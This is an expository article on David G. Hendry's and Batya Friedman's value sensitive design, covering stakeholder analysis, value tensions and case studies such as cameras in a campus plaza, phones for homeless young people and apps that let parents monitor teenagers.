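# David G. Hendry on stakeholder analysis and value tensions in value sensitive design

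## Hendry's work with Friedman and the basic ideas of value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is an approach to designing technology that accounts for human values in a principled way throughout the process. Batya Friedman, a human-computer interaction researcher at the University of Washington, began it in the 1990s. She and David G. Hendry, her colleague at the university's Information School, have since described it in a survey of its methods and in a book now in its second edition. Designers have used it on web browsers, implantable medical devices and information systems for transitional justice, the legal and civic work that follows mass violence. They ask whom a technology will affect and what matters to those people, and they must decide what to build when the answers conflict.

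### Hendry's part in the work

Hendry trained as a computer scientist. According to the UW Information School, he earned his doctorate at the Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen in 1996 with a dissertation on user interfaces for information retrieval. He set up the User Experience Group at Lycos, an early internet search engine, in 1998 and joined the Information School in 2002. He is an associate professor and, according to the school's *Speakers & Workshop Hosts* page for 2026, chair of the master's programme in information management. He and Friedman, now professor emerita, co-direct the university's Value Sensitive Design Lab, according to the publisher's description of *Value Sensitive Design, second edition* at the bookseller Abbey's.

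The foundations of value sensitive design were in place before Hendry arrived. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace them to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Peter Kahn analysed human agency and responsible computer system design and ended by calling for evidence about people's moral psychology. Friedman published an article titled "Value-Sensitive Design" in 1996, and in 1999 she, Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning founded the lab. The UW Information School's *Value Sensitive Design* page lists studies of web browser security (2002), urban simulation (2005) and privacy in public places (2006) among the early landmarks. Hendry's earliest paper with Friedman on the school's list of his publications is from 2008 and is about teaching design.

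From that year Hendry also worked with Jill Woelfer on a long series of studies of homeless young people and technology, covering subjects such as mobile phones and personal safety. In 2012 he and Friedman presented the Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts that designers use to think about stakeholders and values.

Hendry discusses the approach in general terms in several texts. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, describe 14 methods. They chose methods that researchers had invented or heavily adapted for the study of values, preferring those already used in several projects, and left out techniques that designers borrow more or less unchanged from the social sciences. Friedman and Hendry expanded the survey into the third chapter of their 2019 book, between chapters on theory and on applications. Hendry's teaching cases on technology policy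 condense the material for the classroom. Their *Methods* chapter gives the number of methods in the book as 17 and introduces four of them. In 2021 Hendry was first author of a short paper, with Friedman and Stephanie Ballard, on what kind of framework value sensitive design is.

The UW Information School (2026) announced the publication of the book's second edition in April 2026. This edition brings the number of methods to 22, and the Value Sensitive Design Lab says that 40 per cent of the material is new. The survey, both editions and the 2021 paper are all co-authored, so few of their claims are Hendry's alone. Much of what they teach is older than his involvement. The teaching cases refer readers to studies from 2005 to 2007, by Friedman, Borning, Kahn, Jessica Miller and others but not Hendry, for the details of stakeholder analysis, of tracing where a project's values come from, and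 of designing technology and policy together.

### Values, stakeholders and tensions

Friedman and colleagues define a value as what is important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics and morality. Examples in the teaching cases include human dignity, justice and privacy, but also calmness, fun and solitude. Designers using this definition focus on moral matters but can also consider a wish for quiet or for a device that is easy to use.

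A direct stakeholder is someone whose role involves interacting with the technology, usually as a user. An indirect stakeholder is someone the technology affects even though they rarely or never use it.

User-centred design had already given designers ways to improve how users interact with a system, but it could overlook people affected by a system they don't use. The *Methods* chapter gives the example of an electronic health record that doctors and insurance companies can open but patients cannot. An error in the record can lead to the wrong treatment, and a data breach can expose a patient's medical history. A team that tested the system only with its users could make it fast and pleasant for them and still leave patients exposed to both harms. The term "stakeholders" includes patients, so the team has to consider their interests too. According to the chapter, such interests often lead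 to requirements the team would otherwise miss.

A system has a limited number of users but may indirectly affect almost anyone, so designers need grounds for limiting which stakeholders they include. Friedman and colleagues therefore ask for legitimation, a reasoned or empirical case for including a stakeholder group in the design process. In some projects, they consider the reasons for leaving a group out equally important.

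Value tensions may arise between the groups on the list. In a value tension, values favor different design choices but might still be balanced without giving any of them up. With the health record, a doctor may believe that patients would misread the notes and be better off not seeing them, while a patient wants to check the notes for mistakes. Friedman and colleagues compare values to the threads of a spider's web, where touching one moves others. Tensions can arise within one person or between individuals, groups or nations, and they can shift as a person's or a society's priorities change.

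### How people and technology shape each other

Friedman and colleagues base this vocabulary on what they call an interactional stance, the view that people, organisations and societies shape the tools they make, and those tools in turn shape human experience and society. They do not build on technological determinism, which holds that technology drives social change, or on social determinism, which holds that social forces decide what technology becomes and does.

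If that is right, the effect of a product depends partly on the rules and habits around it, and designers can work on those too. In an example from the teaching cases, a hospital wants to reduce medication errors. Engineers make the record system display the fast-acting and slow-acting versions of a drug in contrasting type, and the hospital adopts a code of conduct under which doctor and patient go through the drug list together at least once a year. This review gives the patient, an indirect stakeholder, a chance to catch mistakes without access to the software. Friedman and colleagues argue that designers who treat technology and social arrangements as one design space can find solutions they would miss by working on either alone.

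### Three kinds of investigation

Value sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, designers use analysis or philosophical argument to clarify a project's central ideas. For the health record, they might work out what autonomy means for a patient, and whether it requires access to the record or only a say in treatment. In an empirical investigation, they study the people and the setting, using any of the quantitative or qualitative methods of social science. They might interview doctors and patients about who reads which notes, and why. In a technical investigation, they examine the technology by analysing an existing system or designing a new one. They might trace who can open which parts of the record, then build a version with different permissions.

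Conceptual, empirical and technical investigations correct one another. Interviews can show that patients want access to their records but cannot by themselves establish whether they have a right to it. Neither interviews nor argument will reveal that the existing software cannot hide one page of a record from one reader.

Designers may start with any of the three and go back to each as they learn more. However, according to the 2021 paper, a conceptual analysis of direct and indirect stakeholders is often a useful way to begin a new project.

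### A framework that guides without fixing the steps

In *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021) call value sensitive design "formative", a term they take from Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, who studied how people work with complex technical systems. A formative framework sets bounds and directs designers' attention to certain matters but lets them choose their actions and the order in which to take them, whereas a prescriptive framework lays down the steps by which a team frames a problem and reaches a solution.

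Their example of a prescriptive framework is P7000, a draft standard for dealing with ethical concerns during system design, which the engineering association IEEE has since published as IEEE 7000. They say the draft places specific methods for considering these concerns inside a waterfall model of software development, in which a project moves through set stages in order. Their example of a descriptive framework, which records how designers actually behave, is Katie Shilton's work on "value levers", the features of design work that cause designers to pause over an ethical question.

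Stakeholder analysis shows how the guidance works in practice. Hendry and colleagues start from the theoretical claim that technology affects both direct and indirect stakeholders. From this they derive a commitment that designers must recognise both groups as legitimate, bring their interests into the design process, and analyse likely harms and benefits. The commitment does not prescribe a procedure, so designers choose among methods and toolkits, such as the Envisioning Cards. According to the Value Sensitive Design Lab's *About VSD* page, the cards have been used on projects as different as mobile phones for homeless young people in the United States and national health care systems in East Africa. Designers can also draw on rules of thumb, such as analysing stakeholders early and, when resources are short, deciding which groups to emphasise and which to set aside.

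Experience can also change the theory. Hendry and colleagues give the example of public debate about systemic racism in the United States, which led them to consider stakeholders by individual or community identity as well as by role. They argue that researchers can revise one part without disrupting the rest because the theory is separate from the commitments and methods that rest on it.

They argue against fixed steps mainly because design situations differ too much. A procedure that is too specific may prescribe actions that do not suit the case at hand, and the resulting design may do more harm than good. They also accept that an approach that is too open gives designers too little practical guidance, and they write that value sensitive design has long sought a balance between the two. Their argument is conceptual and does not compare projects run under the two kinds of framework, so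 how often each does harm remains an open question.

A team that follows a prescribed process can show an auditor that it completed each step. Adherence to a formative framework is harder to check. Hendry and colleagues ask designers to be faithful to the theoretical commitments, by which they mean genuine critical engagement, not "some kind of easily recognized conformance". Such engagement may even end in a reasoned decision not to use a commitment, and a manager or regulator would struggle to tell it from a good imitation. Hendry and colleagues allow that the different kinds of framework might complement one another, and an organisation that has to prove its diligence has a clear reason to combine them.

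### Progress, not perfection

Friedman and colleagues' motto for the practice is "progress, not perfection". It means that improvements are worth making even though designers cannot foresee every effect of a technology or satisfy everyone it affects. The Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026) reports a podcast interview in which Friedman described the engineers she had in mind, who say that they are not moral philosophers, have little time, and find the demand for moral imagination paralysing. She and her colleagues wanted a toolkit that such people could use quickly and confidently to build better, if not perfect, systems.

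In the same interview, Hendry said, "Working definitions are your friend," and recommended that organisations and design teams write them to get out of the paralysis. A working definition states what a value means in one project. In the health-record exercise, for example, security means that only authorised direct stakeholders can access medical records. That definition is easier for an engineer to build to, and for a colleague to dispute, than the bare word "security".

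The motto is less lenient than it sounds. In the same passage of the survey, Friedman and colleagues propose human values as a criterion of good design alongside reliability, efficiency and correctness, one by which "systems may be judged poor and designers negligent". They compare it to those older criteria, which engineers also never meet perfectly. The comparison holds only in part, because engineers can often measure reliability and agree on a minimum for a given product, whereas the motto sets no minimum for privacy or dignity. A team can therefore claim progress as readily for a small improvement as for a large one.

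### Hendry on artificial intelligence

Hendry has published little on AI, and his public remarks on it concern teaching and responsible use rather than AI safety. The Information School's list of his publications, which runs to 2022, includes no titles that mention AI. In their 2019 book, he and Friedman observe that institutions increasingly rely on algorithmic systems for decisions about college admissions, hiring and criminal sentencing, and that biases built into these systems could magnify existing inequalities over time.

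Hendry, then faculty chair of the information management programme, spoke about AI more directly in October 2024, when the school introduced a set of elective courses on it. "AI is just a massive development," he told Foote (2024) in *iSchool infuses MSIM curriculum with AI*, calling it the most important thing then happening in society and technology. He said the courses aimed to enable professionals to bring AI into their organisations "in a responsible, value-sensitive manner".

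Hendry and Friedman go further into the subject in the 2026 edition of their book. The publisher lists responsible AI among the problems the book addresses, and the new material covers robots in healthcare and bias in computing. One of the five added methods, data statements, comes from Friedman's work with the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major on documenting the language data that developers use to build language technology.

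## How to identify the people a technology affects

Friedman and Hendry recommend that a design team make a long list of the groups a technology may affect, check it, and cut it to a short list the team can defend. The health record from Hendry's teaching cases is an example small enough to follow from start to finish.

### From a long list to a short one

The team first lists as many groups as it can. In a classroom this takes one short brainstorming session. For a larger project, students can also search scholarly literature, the press and online message boards, or interview people.

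Stakeholder tokens, which Daisy Yoo described in 2018, make listing stakeholders a group exercise. Participants label a small figure for each group, including groups that designers usually leave out, and stand the figures on a large sheet of paper. They might put the groups they see as central in the middle and the rest near the edges, then draw hearts between groups that support each other and broken lines between groups in conflict. In a project on medical aid in dying, the figures were plain wooden peg dolls.

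Next, the team defines each group by role, because one person can relate to the same technology in several ways. A police officer is a direct stakeholder when she drives a patrol car with a video camera, and an indirect one when a colleague's car happens to film her on an evening walk. An urban planner who uses a simulation to compare transport plans for the area where she lives also belongs in two groups. Friedman and Hendry advise teams to work through awkward cases like these because doing so often improves the definitions.

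Once the team has defined roles, it can separate direct stakeholders from indirect ones. The *Methods* chapter of the teaching cases lists doctors, nurses and other medical staff as direct stakeholders in the health record, along with insurance companies that bill patients, researchers who look for trends, and regulators who check compliance with US health privacy law. Patients and their families are indirect stakeholders. A doctor who becomes a patient moves from the first list to the second.

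Changing the design also changes the lists. If patients gain access to their records, they become direct stakeholders, while their families remain indirect. The team then has new questions to answer, such as what an adolescent patient should see, how a blind patient will read the record, and whether a relative can open it in an emergency. A stakeholder analysis therefore applies only to one version of a system, and a team that adds a feature may need to redo the analysis.

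For each group, the team records possible benefits and harms. Friedman and Hendry suggest looking beyond individuals to society and the environment. They note that medical record systems may affect the economics of health care, so society might count as an indirect stakeholder.

The team then checks its list against evidence from the people concerned. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues cite a project on a phone app for public transport passengers, in which Kari Watkins and others identified bus drivers as key indirect stakeholders. Researchers studying phone software for monitoring teenagers asked parents to imagine using it, and then to imagine a parent of their teenager's friend using it.

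Finally, the team shortens the list. Friedman and Hendry's rule of thumb is to give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the technology affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Patients qualify under the first part, and the general public might qualify under the second. The team gives a reason for each choice. For example, it might decide not to interview regulators because the law already states what they require.

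The rule leaves much to judgement, because Friedman and Hendry do not say how strong an effect or how large a group must be. A team could easily leave out a small group with moderate losses. Checking the list before cutting it reduces this risk somewhat, because a team that consults only the groups it has already chosen is unlikely to learn that it underestimated the harm to a group it left out.

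### Roles that designers tend to miss

Friedman and Hendry describe two common positions that indirect stakeholders can be in. One is the bystander, who is close to someone using the technology. A bus passenger may have to sit through a stranger's loud phone call, but in an emergency the same passenger may be glad that somebody nearby has a phone. The team therefore needs to record benefits to bystanders as well as harms.

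A "human data point" is someone whose data a system records but who cannot access it directly. Examples are patients in the health record and drivers whose number plates a street camera reads. The *Methods* chapter calls such people data subjects and includes online shoppers, whose clicks and mouse movements a business stores and analyses. Shoppers use the shop's website but not the analytics software, which is the technology in this example. A team therefore has to decide exactly which system it is analysing before it can classify anyone.

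The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders can still be unclear. Friedman and Hendry class snow leopards that wear tracking collars as direct stakeholders, but they compare wolves in similar collars to people who are data points, who are indirect stakeholders.

Designers do not expect some roles. Friedman and Hendry call these atypical roles "nontargeted" and typical, expected ones "targeted", a distinction from a 2008 paper by Lisa Nathan, Friedman and others. Employees who band together to game a shared work system hold a nontargeted role. So does a trusted insider who becomes a thief, a malicious role that matters in security work. In the health-record case, a billing clerk who looks up a neighbour might hold such a role. The team includes the clerk in its analysis to protect everyone else.

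A technology can also affect bystanders by putting them in a position to help its user. Kyle Rector, Friedman and others imagined a blind runner who uses a head-mounted display and headphones to stay in lane on a public track. If the runner veers off, sighted runners nearby may feel they should help but may not know how to do so without slighting the runner's independence. A list of people who gain or lose directly from the device could omit these sighted runners.

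Friedman and Hendry also ask designers to consider "special populations", meaning people outside the mainstream, such as children, victims of domestic violence, religious minorities, celebrities and people who do not use technology. Who belongs varies by society. Considering these groups can improve a product for others too, since someone using an ordinary phone app may hand it to a child or an elderly parent.

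Stakeholders can include organisations and future generations, as well as rivers, historic buildings and sacred mountaintops. In one classroom example, killer whales disturbed by boat noise are bystanders. Friedman and Hendry leave open how a project should give such stakeholders standing and how designers should work out their interests.

### Cameras in a public plaza

In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Washington wanted to know whether a live view on a screen could give office workers some of the benefits of a real window. They put a high-definition camera on top of a campus building overlooking a plaza with a fountain, and covered an office window below it with a 50-inch screen showing the same scene. They had not planned to study privacy, but through a stakeholder analysis they noticed the people who walked through the plaza and appeared on the screen.

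In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) acknowledged that almost anyone, including future generations, could be an indirect stakeholder. They chose the people in a plaza that a camera was showing live in someone's office, because the camera clearly affected them. They surveyed 750 of these people in the plaza, using a questionnaire that explained that the video was shown live in the office and that faces were recognisable.

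Fifty-three per cent were surprised to learn of the camera. Only 22 per cent called the display a violation of privacy, but more objected when the researchers asked about particular places where the screen might be. Twenty-four per cent said it was "not all right" to put the screen in an office in the same building that had an outside window, and 47 per cent said the same of an apartment half a mile away. Forty-five per cent accepted all seven locations they were asked about. The other 55 per cent objected to at least one, the same share that Kahn said had "some concern" in the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006). A team that asked only the general question about privacy would have missed much of this unease.

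Friedman and colleagues then interviewed 120 people in four groups of 30, each with equal numbers of men and women. One group was in the plaza, and another sat in the office watching the screen. The other two sat in the same office and imagined the screen, one with the real window uncovered and the other with a curtain drawn across it. The table compares the people watching the screen with those in the plaza.

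| "Not all right" to show the plaza on a screen in ... | Men watching | Women watching | Men in the plaza | Women in the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an office with a window in the same building | 0% | 27% | 27% | 33% |
| an apartment half a mile away | 0% | 53% | 21% | 47% |
| an apartment in Tokyo | 0% | 53% | 27% | 50% |
| millions of homes worldwide | 0% | 47% | 40% | 50% |

Men who were watching the screen rarely objected to any location, while men in the plaza objected significantly more often. Women objected about equally often whether they were watching the screen or in the plaza. Men who only imagined the screen answered much like the men in the plaza, so sitting in front of the actual view may be why the men watching the screen objected less.

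A conventional user test in that office would therefore have caught the problem without any interviews outside, but only if it included women. The study supports asking a wider range of users as well as indirect stakeholders. Each column of the table represents only about 15 people, and 90 per cent of the interviewees were aged 18 to 25.

Friedman and colleagues suggested that women feel more vulnerable, for example to stalking, and carry that concern into more of their roles, but the comparison between the groups does not test this explanation. When Friedman and a Swedish team repeated the plaza part of the research at a university in Sweden, participants were more concerned about privacy overall, and the difference between men and women was smaller.

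### Phones and homeless young people

Hendry worked on a study published in 2011, *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones*, in which the users, unlike those in the plaza, were the vulnerable group and some of the indirect stakeholders had power over them. Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues treated homeless young people in Seattle's University District as the main direct stakeholders. An earlier stakeholder analysis had identified service providers, police officers and community members as important indirect groups.

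The researchers asked 43 people from the four groups how a phone could help keep a homeless young person safe: 19 homeless young people aged 19 to 32, four staff members of service agencies, two university police officers and 18 people at a neighbourhood street fair. Participants wrote a short story, real or invented, about a phone and safety, and took part in a discussion. Everyone except the people at the street fair also marked safe and unsafe places for homeless young people on two maps of the district, one for daytime and one for night.

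In about half of the 43 stories, someone in trouble phones for help, as one would expect. Others described uses that a designer of emergency features might not think of. One young man wrote about friends who called to warn him that the police were coming, which gave him time to hide his marijuana. Another would use his phone to record officers who harassed him. A young woman wrote that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking made a "weirdo" less likely to pick her up, whether or not she was on a call.

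Some young people thought a phone could make them less safe. A person who called the police about a crime might get a beating later for "snitching", and an expensive phone might make a confrontation worse. Woelfer and colleagues concluded that a phone should let its owner call for help or record an incident without anyone noticing, for example by pressing a panic button without looking.

Stories from the other groups point to people who would have to receive a call or a photograph and act on it. A service provider described a young woman who photographed a man harassing her where she slept and sent the picture to the police and agency staff. A police officer, imagining himself homeless, thought of calling a shelter for a bed. A community member asked whether the police would come at all. The safety feature depends on the people who respond, even if they never touch the young person's phone.

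The study is better evidence of the range of concerns than of differences between groups. Woelfer and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups' stories, and noted that the samples were small and the data not always comparable. Recruitment and setting may also have affected the maps. Young people marked service agencies as safe in 28 of 32 cases, but staff at one of the agencies had recruited them and the sessions took place at a drop-in centre. Young people who avoid such agencies might have marked the maps differently.

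Asking people can also carry a risk. One participant said, "Letting people know where I feel safe, makes me feel less safe." The researchers had partly anticipated this and allowed invented stories and vague marks on the maps, so people could convey something important without exposing themselves.

### How the analysis goes wrong

Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that nothing guarantees a complete list of stakeholders. People use a technology in ways its designers did not foresee, and those uses affect new groups. The camera team could see the people in the plaza on its own screen. A group that never appears in the data, or that suffers only after years of use, is much easier to overlook. A team has no way to test whether it has missed such a group.

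The search for affected people has no natural end. Once designers count the energy a device consumes and the supply chain behind it, they can argue that it affects all of humanity. Most value sensitive design projects have considered only people fairly close to the place of use. This makes the work manageable, but it can leave out the people who mine the materials or live beside the waste.

Unequal power causes problems even when the list of stakeholders is good. Friedman and Hendry give the example of assembly-line workers, who may have little control over a system their employer introduces. They recommend giving such people a real chance to raise concerns with as little risk as possible. A project's stated values can also help justify including them. However, Friedman and Hendry wrote in 2019 that value sensitive design had not explicitly addressed how to handle differences in power. An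 employer can invite workers to speak and then ignore them, and the stakeholder analysis would not show it.

Friedman and Hendry credit a 2011 paper by Yetim with the proposal to use discourse ethics when deciding whose claims to consider. Discourse ethics holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free and open argument. That would give excluded groups a standard to appeal to, but it requires people to argue as equals, which they can seldom do in a factory or a police station.

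Some stakeholders, such as future generations and killer whales, cannot answer a designer's questions, and toddlers and people with advanced dementia may be unable to. Friedman and Hendry recommend advocates for groups whose members cannot represent themselves, but they do not explain how a team should choose an advocate or check that the advocate has understood the group's interests.

In the Seattle study, agency staff knew the young people well and would have been obvious advocates for them. But one young man told the researchers that the service providers "sometimes don't make me feel safe", and that some who seemed friendly turned out to be harsh. A team that interviewed only the staff would probably not have heard this.

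## How to find and describe tensions between values

A stakeholder analysis lists groups and the likely benefits and harms for each. Often a feature that benefits one group harms another. Researchers in value sensitive design first called these clashes design trade-offs, later value conflicts and most recently value tensions. Friedman and Hendry argue that each term leads designers to seek a different kind of solution.

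### Trade-off, conflict or tension

They explain the difference using privacy, defined here as being left alone, and security, defined as being watched for one's own protection. A designer who sees a trade-off assumes that more of one must mean less of the other, and so looks for the least bad balance between them.

A designer who sees a value conflict between privacy and security accepts that the two may oppose each other, without assuming that either must be sacrificed. Friedman and Hendry give the example of a local network with no wireless or internet connection, which can provide both privacy and security. But the network may be impractical for people who need the data from elsewhere, so it puts a third value, access, at risk.

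A designer who sees a value tension looks for a balance that keeps each value intact. For example, a system might support privacy by letting people give some types of information anonymously in some contexts. For other types in other contexts, it might require a known source, which supports security by making people accountable.

Friedman and Hendry prefer "tension" because, in their experience, it opens up the broadest range of designs. This is plausible, since a team that thinks it must choose between privacy and security has little reason to go through the types of information one by one, and would probably never arrive at selective anonymity. But they base this on practice and cite no comparison of teams that used different terms.

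The word can also hide losses. A system may preserve a value overall while a particular person loses it. Under selective anonymity, an employee who has to sign a complaint about her manager loses privacy where she most needs it, however well the system protects her elsewhere. With the isolated network, the loss is in access instead, which a team watching only privacy and security could miss.

Friedman and Hendry advise designers to treat tensions between values as constraints on the design rather than as either/or choices. They acknowledge, however, that a design supporting one value sometimes directly hinders another, and that some cases must end in a trade-off. The stakeholders may then need a good deal of discussion to find out what is workable.

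In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues wrote more bluntly that designers often have to settle clashes between values "in the form of design trade-offs", and advised them to state how each trade-off affects different groups. Their example was the live view of the campus plaza, which may benefit people in windowless offices but reduce the privacy and security of those walking past. In the corresponding passage of their 2019 book, Friedman and Hendry write of value tensions rather than trade-offs and omit this advice, although they still ask for the harms and benefits to each group. The older advice is worth keeping. A team can look for a balance first and then, once it has a design, record what each group has lost.

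According to the *Glossary* in Hendry's teaching cases, people can deal with a value tension through a cost-benefit analysis, a design that resolves it, or dialogue in which they accept that it remains unresolved. For instance, doctors and patients could agree on a rule for reading notes while still disagreeing about whether patients ought to read them.

### Where tensions arise and how they change

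Some tensions arise within one person. Someone may want to be a friend who always answers and also want uninterrupted time to work. Friedman and Hendry point out that people had to balance those wishes long before mobile phones, but phones made this harder because their owners could be reached at any hour.

Other tensions are between two people, such as a parent and a teenager, or between two groups. Friedman and Hendry give an example of a tension between groups at a newspaper, drawn from research on computers in organisations, but they don't name the study or the newspaper. Reporters wanted to keep drafts to themselves until they were ready to share them, while editors wanted to know what reporters were writing and how the stories were coming along. The newspaper then brought in a computer system that let editors open reporters' files without asking or telling them. When the reporters found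 out, some began saving drafts under obscure file names.

The system's design entirely favoured the editors, and the reporters partly reversed that. Both groups were direct stakeholders, so looking for overlooked bystanders would not have revealed the problem. The designers needed to ask what each group valued about the old arrangement.

The balance between values also changes over time. A single person may enjoy spontaneity and risk, then prefer safer habits after having children. A start-up with few rules may adopt more as it grows. A country recovering from widespread violence may limit free expression for the sake of security, then relax the limits as its institutions become stable. Such changes can remove an old tension and create a new one. A balance that suits a 13-year-old and her parents is unlikely to suit them when she is 17, and a monitoring app with fixed settings would keep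 the earlier balance in place. People in different cultures may also experience the same pair of values differently.

### From harms and benefits to named values

To find tensions, the team starts with its list of harms and benefits and asks which values each one concerns. The answer is obvious for an invasion of privacy but less so for other entries. If a robot provides companionship, for example, the benefit may involve its owner's psychological welfare, but also accountability, identity and whether the robot deserves moral consideration.

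A ready-made list of values can speed up this step and help persuade sceptical colleagues that values belong in design work. Friedman and Hendry warn that any such list is incomplete and may lead a team to favour the values on it over equally important ones. They recommend asking stakeholders as well.

The team then writes a working definition of each value in a few sentences and can draw the criteria from philosophical literature. Friedman and others did this for informed consent online, using the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethics for research on human subjects. "Informed" requires disclosure and comprehension, and "consent" requires voluntariness, competence and a clear opportunity to agree or decline. Millett, Friedman and Felten used these criteria to examine how the two leading web browsers of 1995 to 1999 handled cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer.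 The browser makers had added many options over those years, but by default the browsers still accepted every cookie without showing the user.

Definitions can also show whether two values clash. In the health-record exercise in *Methods*, "information access" means that people can easily read records in a browser or on a phone, while security limits the records to authorised direct stakeholders. Whether the two clash depends largely on who is authorised. If patients are, much of the apparent clash disappears, and the team can turn to narrower problems such as a lost phone.

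Precise names help for the same reason. Friedman and Hendry list five pairs of values from the research literature:

| Values in tension | Technology |
|---|---|
| Accountability and privacy | A shared code library at a software company |
| Trust and safety | Phone apps for monitoring teenagers |
| Environmental sustainability and economic development | A simulation for urban planning |
| Privacy and access | Public records online |
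| Control and autonomy | Software that tailors persuasion to each person |

The *Glossary* adds access and security as the classic pair in information systems. "Privacy versus safety" and "autonomy versus security" are a reader's shorthand for cases like these and appear on neither list. The shorthand can mislead, because safety and security often call for different measures. Encrypting a teenager's location improves security by helping to keep it from strangers, but it does not stop a parent from reading the location or, by itself, make the teenager safer on the way home.

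### Whose value is it?

A team also needs to know where each value comes from. Designers can easily mistake their own convictions for the purpose of the project or the wishes of the public. In a value source analysis, they sort the values into project values, designer values and stakeholder values.

Project values come from sponsors, clients or the project's stated goals. The parties may have negotiated these values in public or tied them to funding, and the team can later use them to judge the finished system. Designer values include professional standards, such as an engineer's belief that information systems should be secure. Friedman and Hendry remind designers that a project does not have to support every relevant value they hold.

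The standard case is UrbanSim, a large computer simulation of land use and transport that Alan Borning and others built to help planners and the public compare policies. The designers were committed to making urban planning more democratic and to representing different stakeholders' views fairly, but they themselves leaned towards protecting the environment. Some stakeholders cared more about economic development, and many held their views strongly.

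This mix was risky because a simulation can favour one side even when all its numbers are correct. If the team had built detailed measures of air quality first and left measures of employment for later, every comparison of policies would have favoured the designers' own concerns. Borning and his colleagues wrote down principles and a scheme for deciding what to work on first, and held regular design reviews to check that the project's values were getting proper attention. They also made the software flexible enough to add new land-use, transport and environmental measures later. Such reviews depend on who attends them, since people who share a leaning may not notice it.

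Designers can also describe themselves to their readers. Daisy Yoo and others did this in their work on Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal, a collection of video interviews with staff of the international court that tried cases from the 1994 genocide. They gave the team's professions and home countries, and stated that the work was independent of the Rwandan government, the tribunal and the United Nations. They also noted that their Rwandan partner was a Quaker-based organisation, though readers still have to judge what difference any of these facts made.

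### Value scenarios

Some tensions appear only when people picture a technology in daily life. Designers have long written scenarios to work out how a person would use a particular feature. In 2007 Lisa Nathan, Predrag Klasnja and Friedman extended the technique to value scenarios, which also cover indirect stakeholders, the values at stake, and what happens when many people use the technology for a long time.

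*Methods* describes a value scenario as a story in which a character with a background and a motive pursues a goal, meets obstacles and reaches a resolution, which may be unsatisfactory. The story can be as short as 50 words or longer than 600. Designers may write scenarios themselves before they talk to anyone, or ask stakeholders to write them, as the researchers in Seattle did when they asked homeless young people to write about phones.

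Stories written to find out what people value can later help test a design. In a 2013 study, Yoo, Hendry and others asked homeless young people, service providers and police officers to build model phones that might keep a homeless young person safe. They then handed out 11 of the stories from the earlier study. Each participant chose one, considered the model in light of it, and recorded what to change or why no change was necessary.

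### Asking about features

In interviews, Friedman and Hendry have often found it unhelpful to ask people to balance two values in the abstract, for example by setting a slider between reputation and trust. They prefer to ask how a feature affects one value. For a system that allows anonymous replies, they might ask people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that they would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply. An engineer can act on that answer but could not work out what to build from a slider set at 60 per cent trust.

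Researchers can also vary one aspect of a feature at a time. In a study of public records online, Munson and others asked people how comfortable they would be with other people searching the records by state, city, neighbourhood, home address, and first and last name. The answers can show the point at which privacy begins to outweigh access for a given person.

Asking "Why?" helps to separate values that a first answer combines. Friedman and Hendry imagine an older person who dislikes a video system that lets relatives check on her. Asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, because then they won't worry that she is alone, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she says she might have a new friend, which is none of their business. Her first answer suggests that a signal that someone is visiting, without a picture, would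 satisfy both her and her family.

### Parents, teenagers and phones

Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010), in *Parenting from the Pocket*, used most of these techniques to study phone apps that parents could use to monitor teenagers. They wanted to understand what, if anything, developers should build. Friedman and Borning were co-authors, but Hendry was not.

They began by writing about 20 value scenarios. In one, a widowed father named Paul trusts his 14-year-old son, Ben, until a colleague tells him that parents who do not track their children are negligent. Paul secretly installs an app that lets him read Ben's messages and listen through the phone's microphone. Over several months, he finds that Ben has been telling the truth. He also learns a lot about Ben's best friend, Jon, and wonders whether he is spying on Jon too and whether he should tell Jon's parents. Then Ben catches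 him, storms out and throws the phone away, and their relationship never fully recovers.

The story shows harms that a list of features would not. Paul damages his son's trust without finding any danger. Jon loses privacy through an app on someone else's phone, and the colleague's remark suggests that monitoring could become expected of good parents.

In another scenario, a man follows 15-year-old Naomi off a bus, but she gets away safely. Her mother later suggests an app called uSafe, which lets Naomi send messages and photographs to a server whenever she feels uneasy. The server keeps them for six months and releases them only under a court warrant. Naomi likes the app because she controls it and her parents can't use it to watch her.

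Safety and autonomy seem compatible in Naomi's story and in conflict in Paul's, largely because the apps differ in who decides when to send information. But the researchers also chose how each story ends. A scenario can suggest what might go wrong or right, but not how often real families would react that way.

Czeskis and colleagues interviewed 18 people, nine teenagers and their parents. They asked participants to imagine a phone that recognises parts of a teenager's situation and reports them to a parent under certain conditions, and showed them possible features with rough mock-ups.

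Each participant considered the phone from two positions. A teenager, Alice, first said what she would accept if her own phone reported to her parent. She then imagined that her friend Bob had the phone, so Bob's parent would learn things about Alice whenever the two were together. Parents also answered from both positions. Because each participant answered as both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, the study did not need to recruit a separate group. It could also identify people who would accept monitoring within their own family but object when another family did it.

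Participants were much more concerned about a phone that reported a teenager's inner state, such as mood, than about one that reported outward facts, such as location. Their answers also differed significantly depending on whether there was an emergency and whether the phone notified the teenager that it was collecting information.

Teenagers and their parents largely agreed on how much the teenagers should share, and where they disagreed, the teenager was usually willing to share more than the parent wanted. The researchers had expected teenagers to want to share less than their parents wished. A designer who assumed that parents always want more data could have built a more intrusive app than either side wanted.

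Czeskis and colleagues drew a technical goal from the interviews: the system should strongly protect information about a teenager in ordinary situations and release it immediately to the appropriate people in an emergency. This goal balances the teenager's privacy with the parents' need for help in an emergency, which is the kind of balance Friedman and Hendry hope to find.

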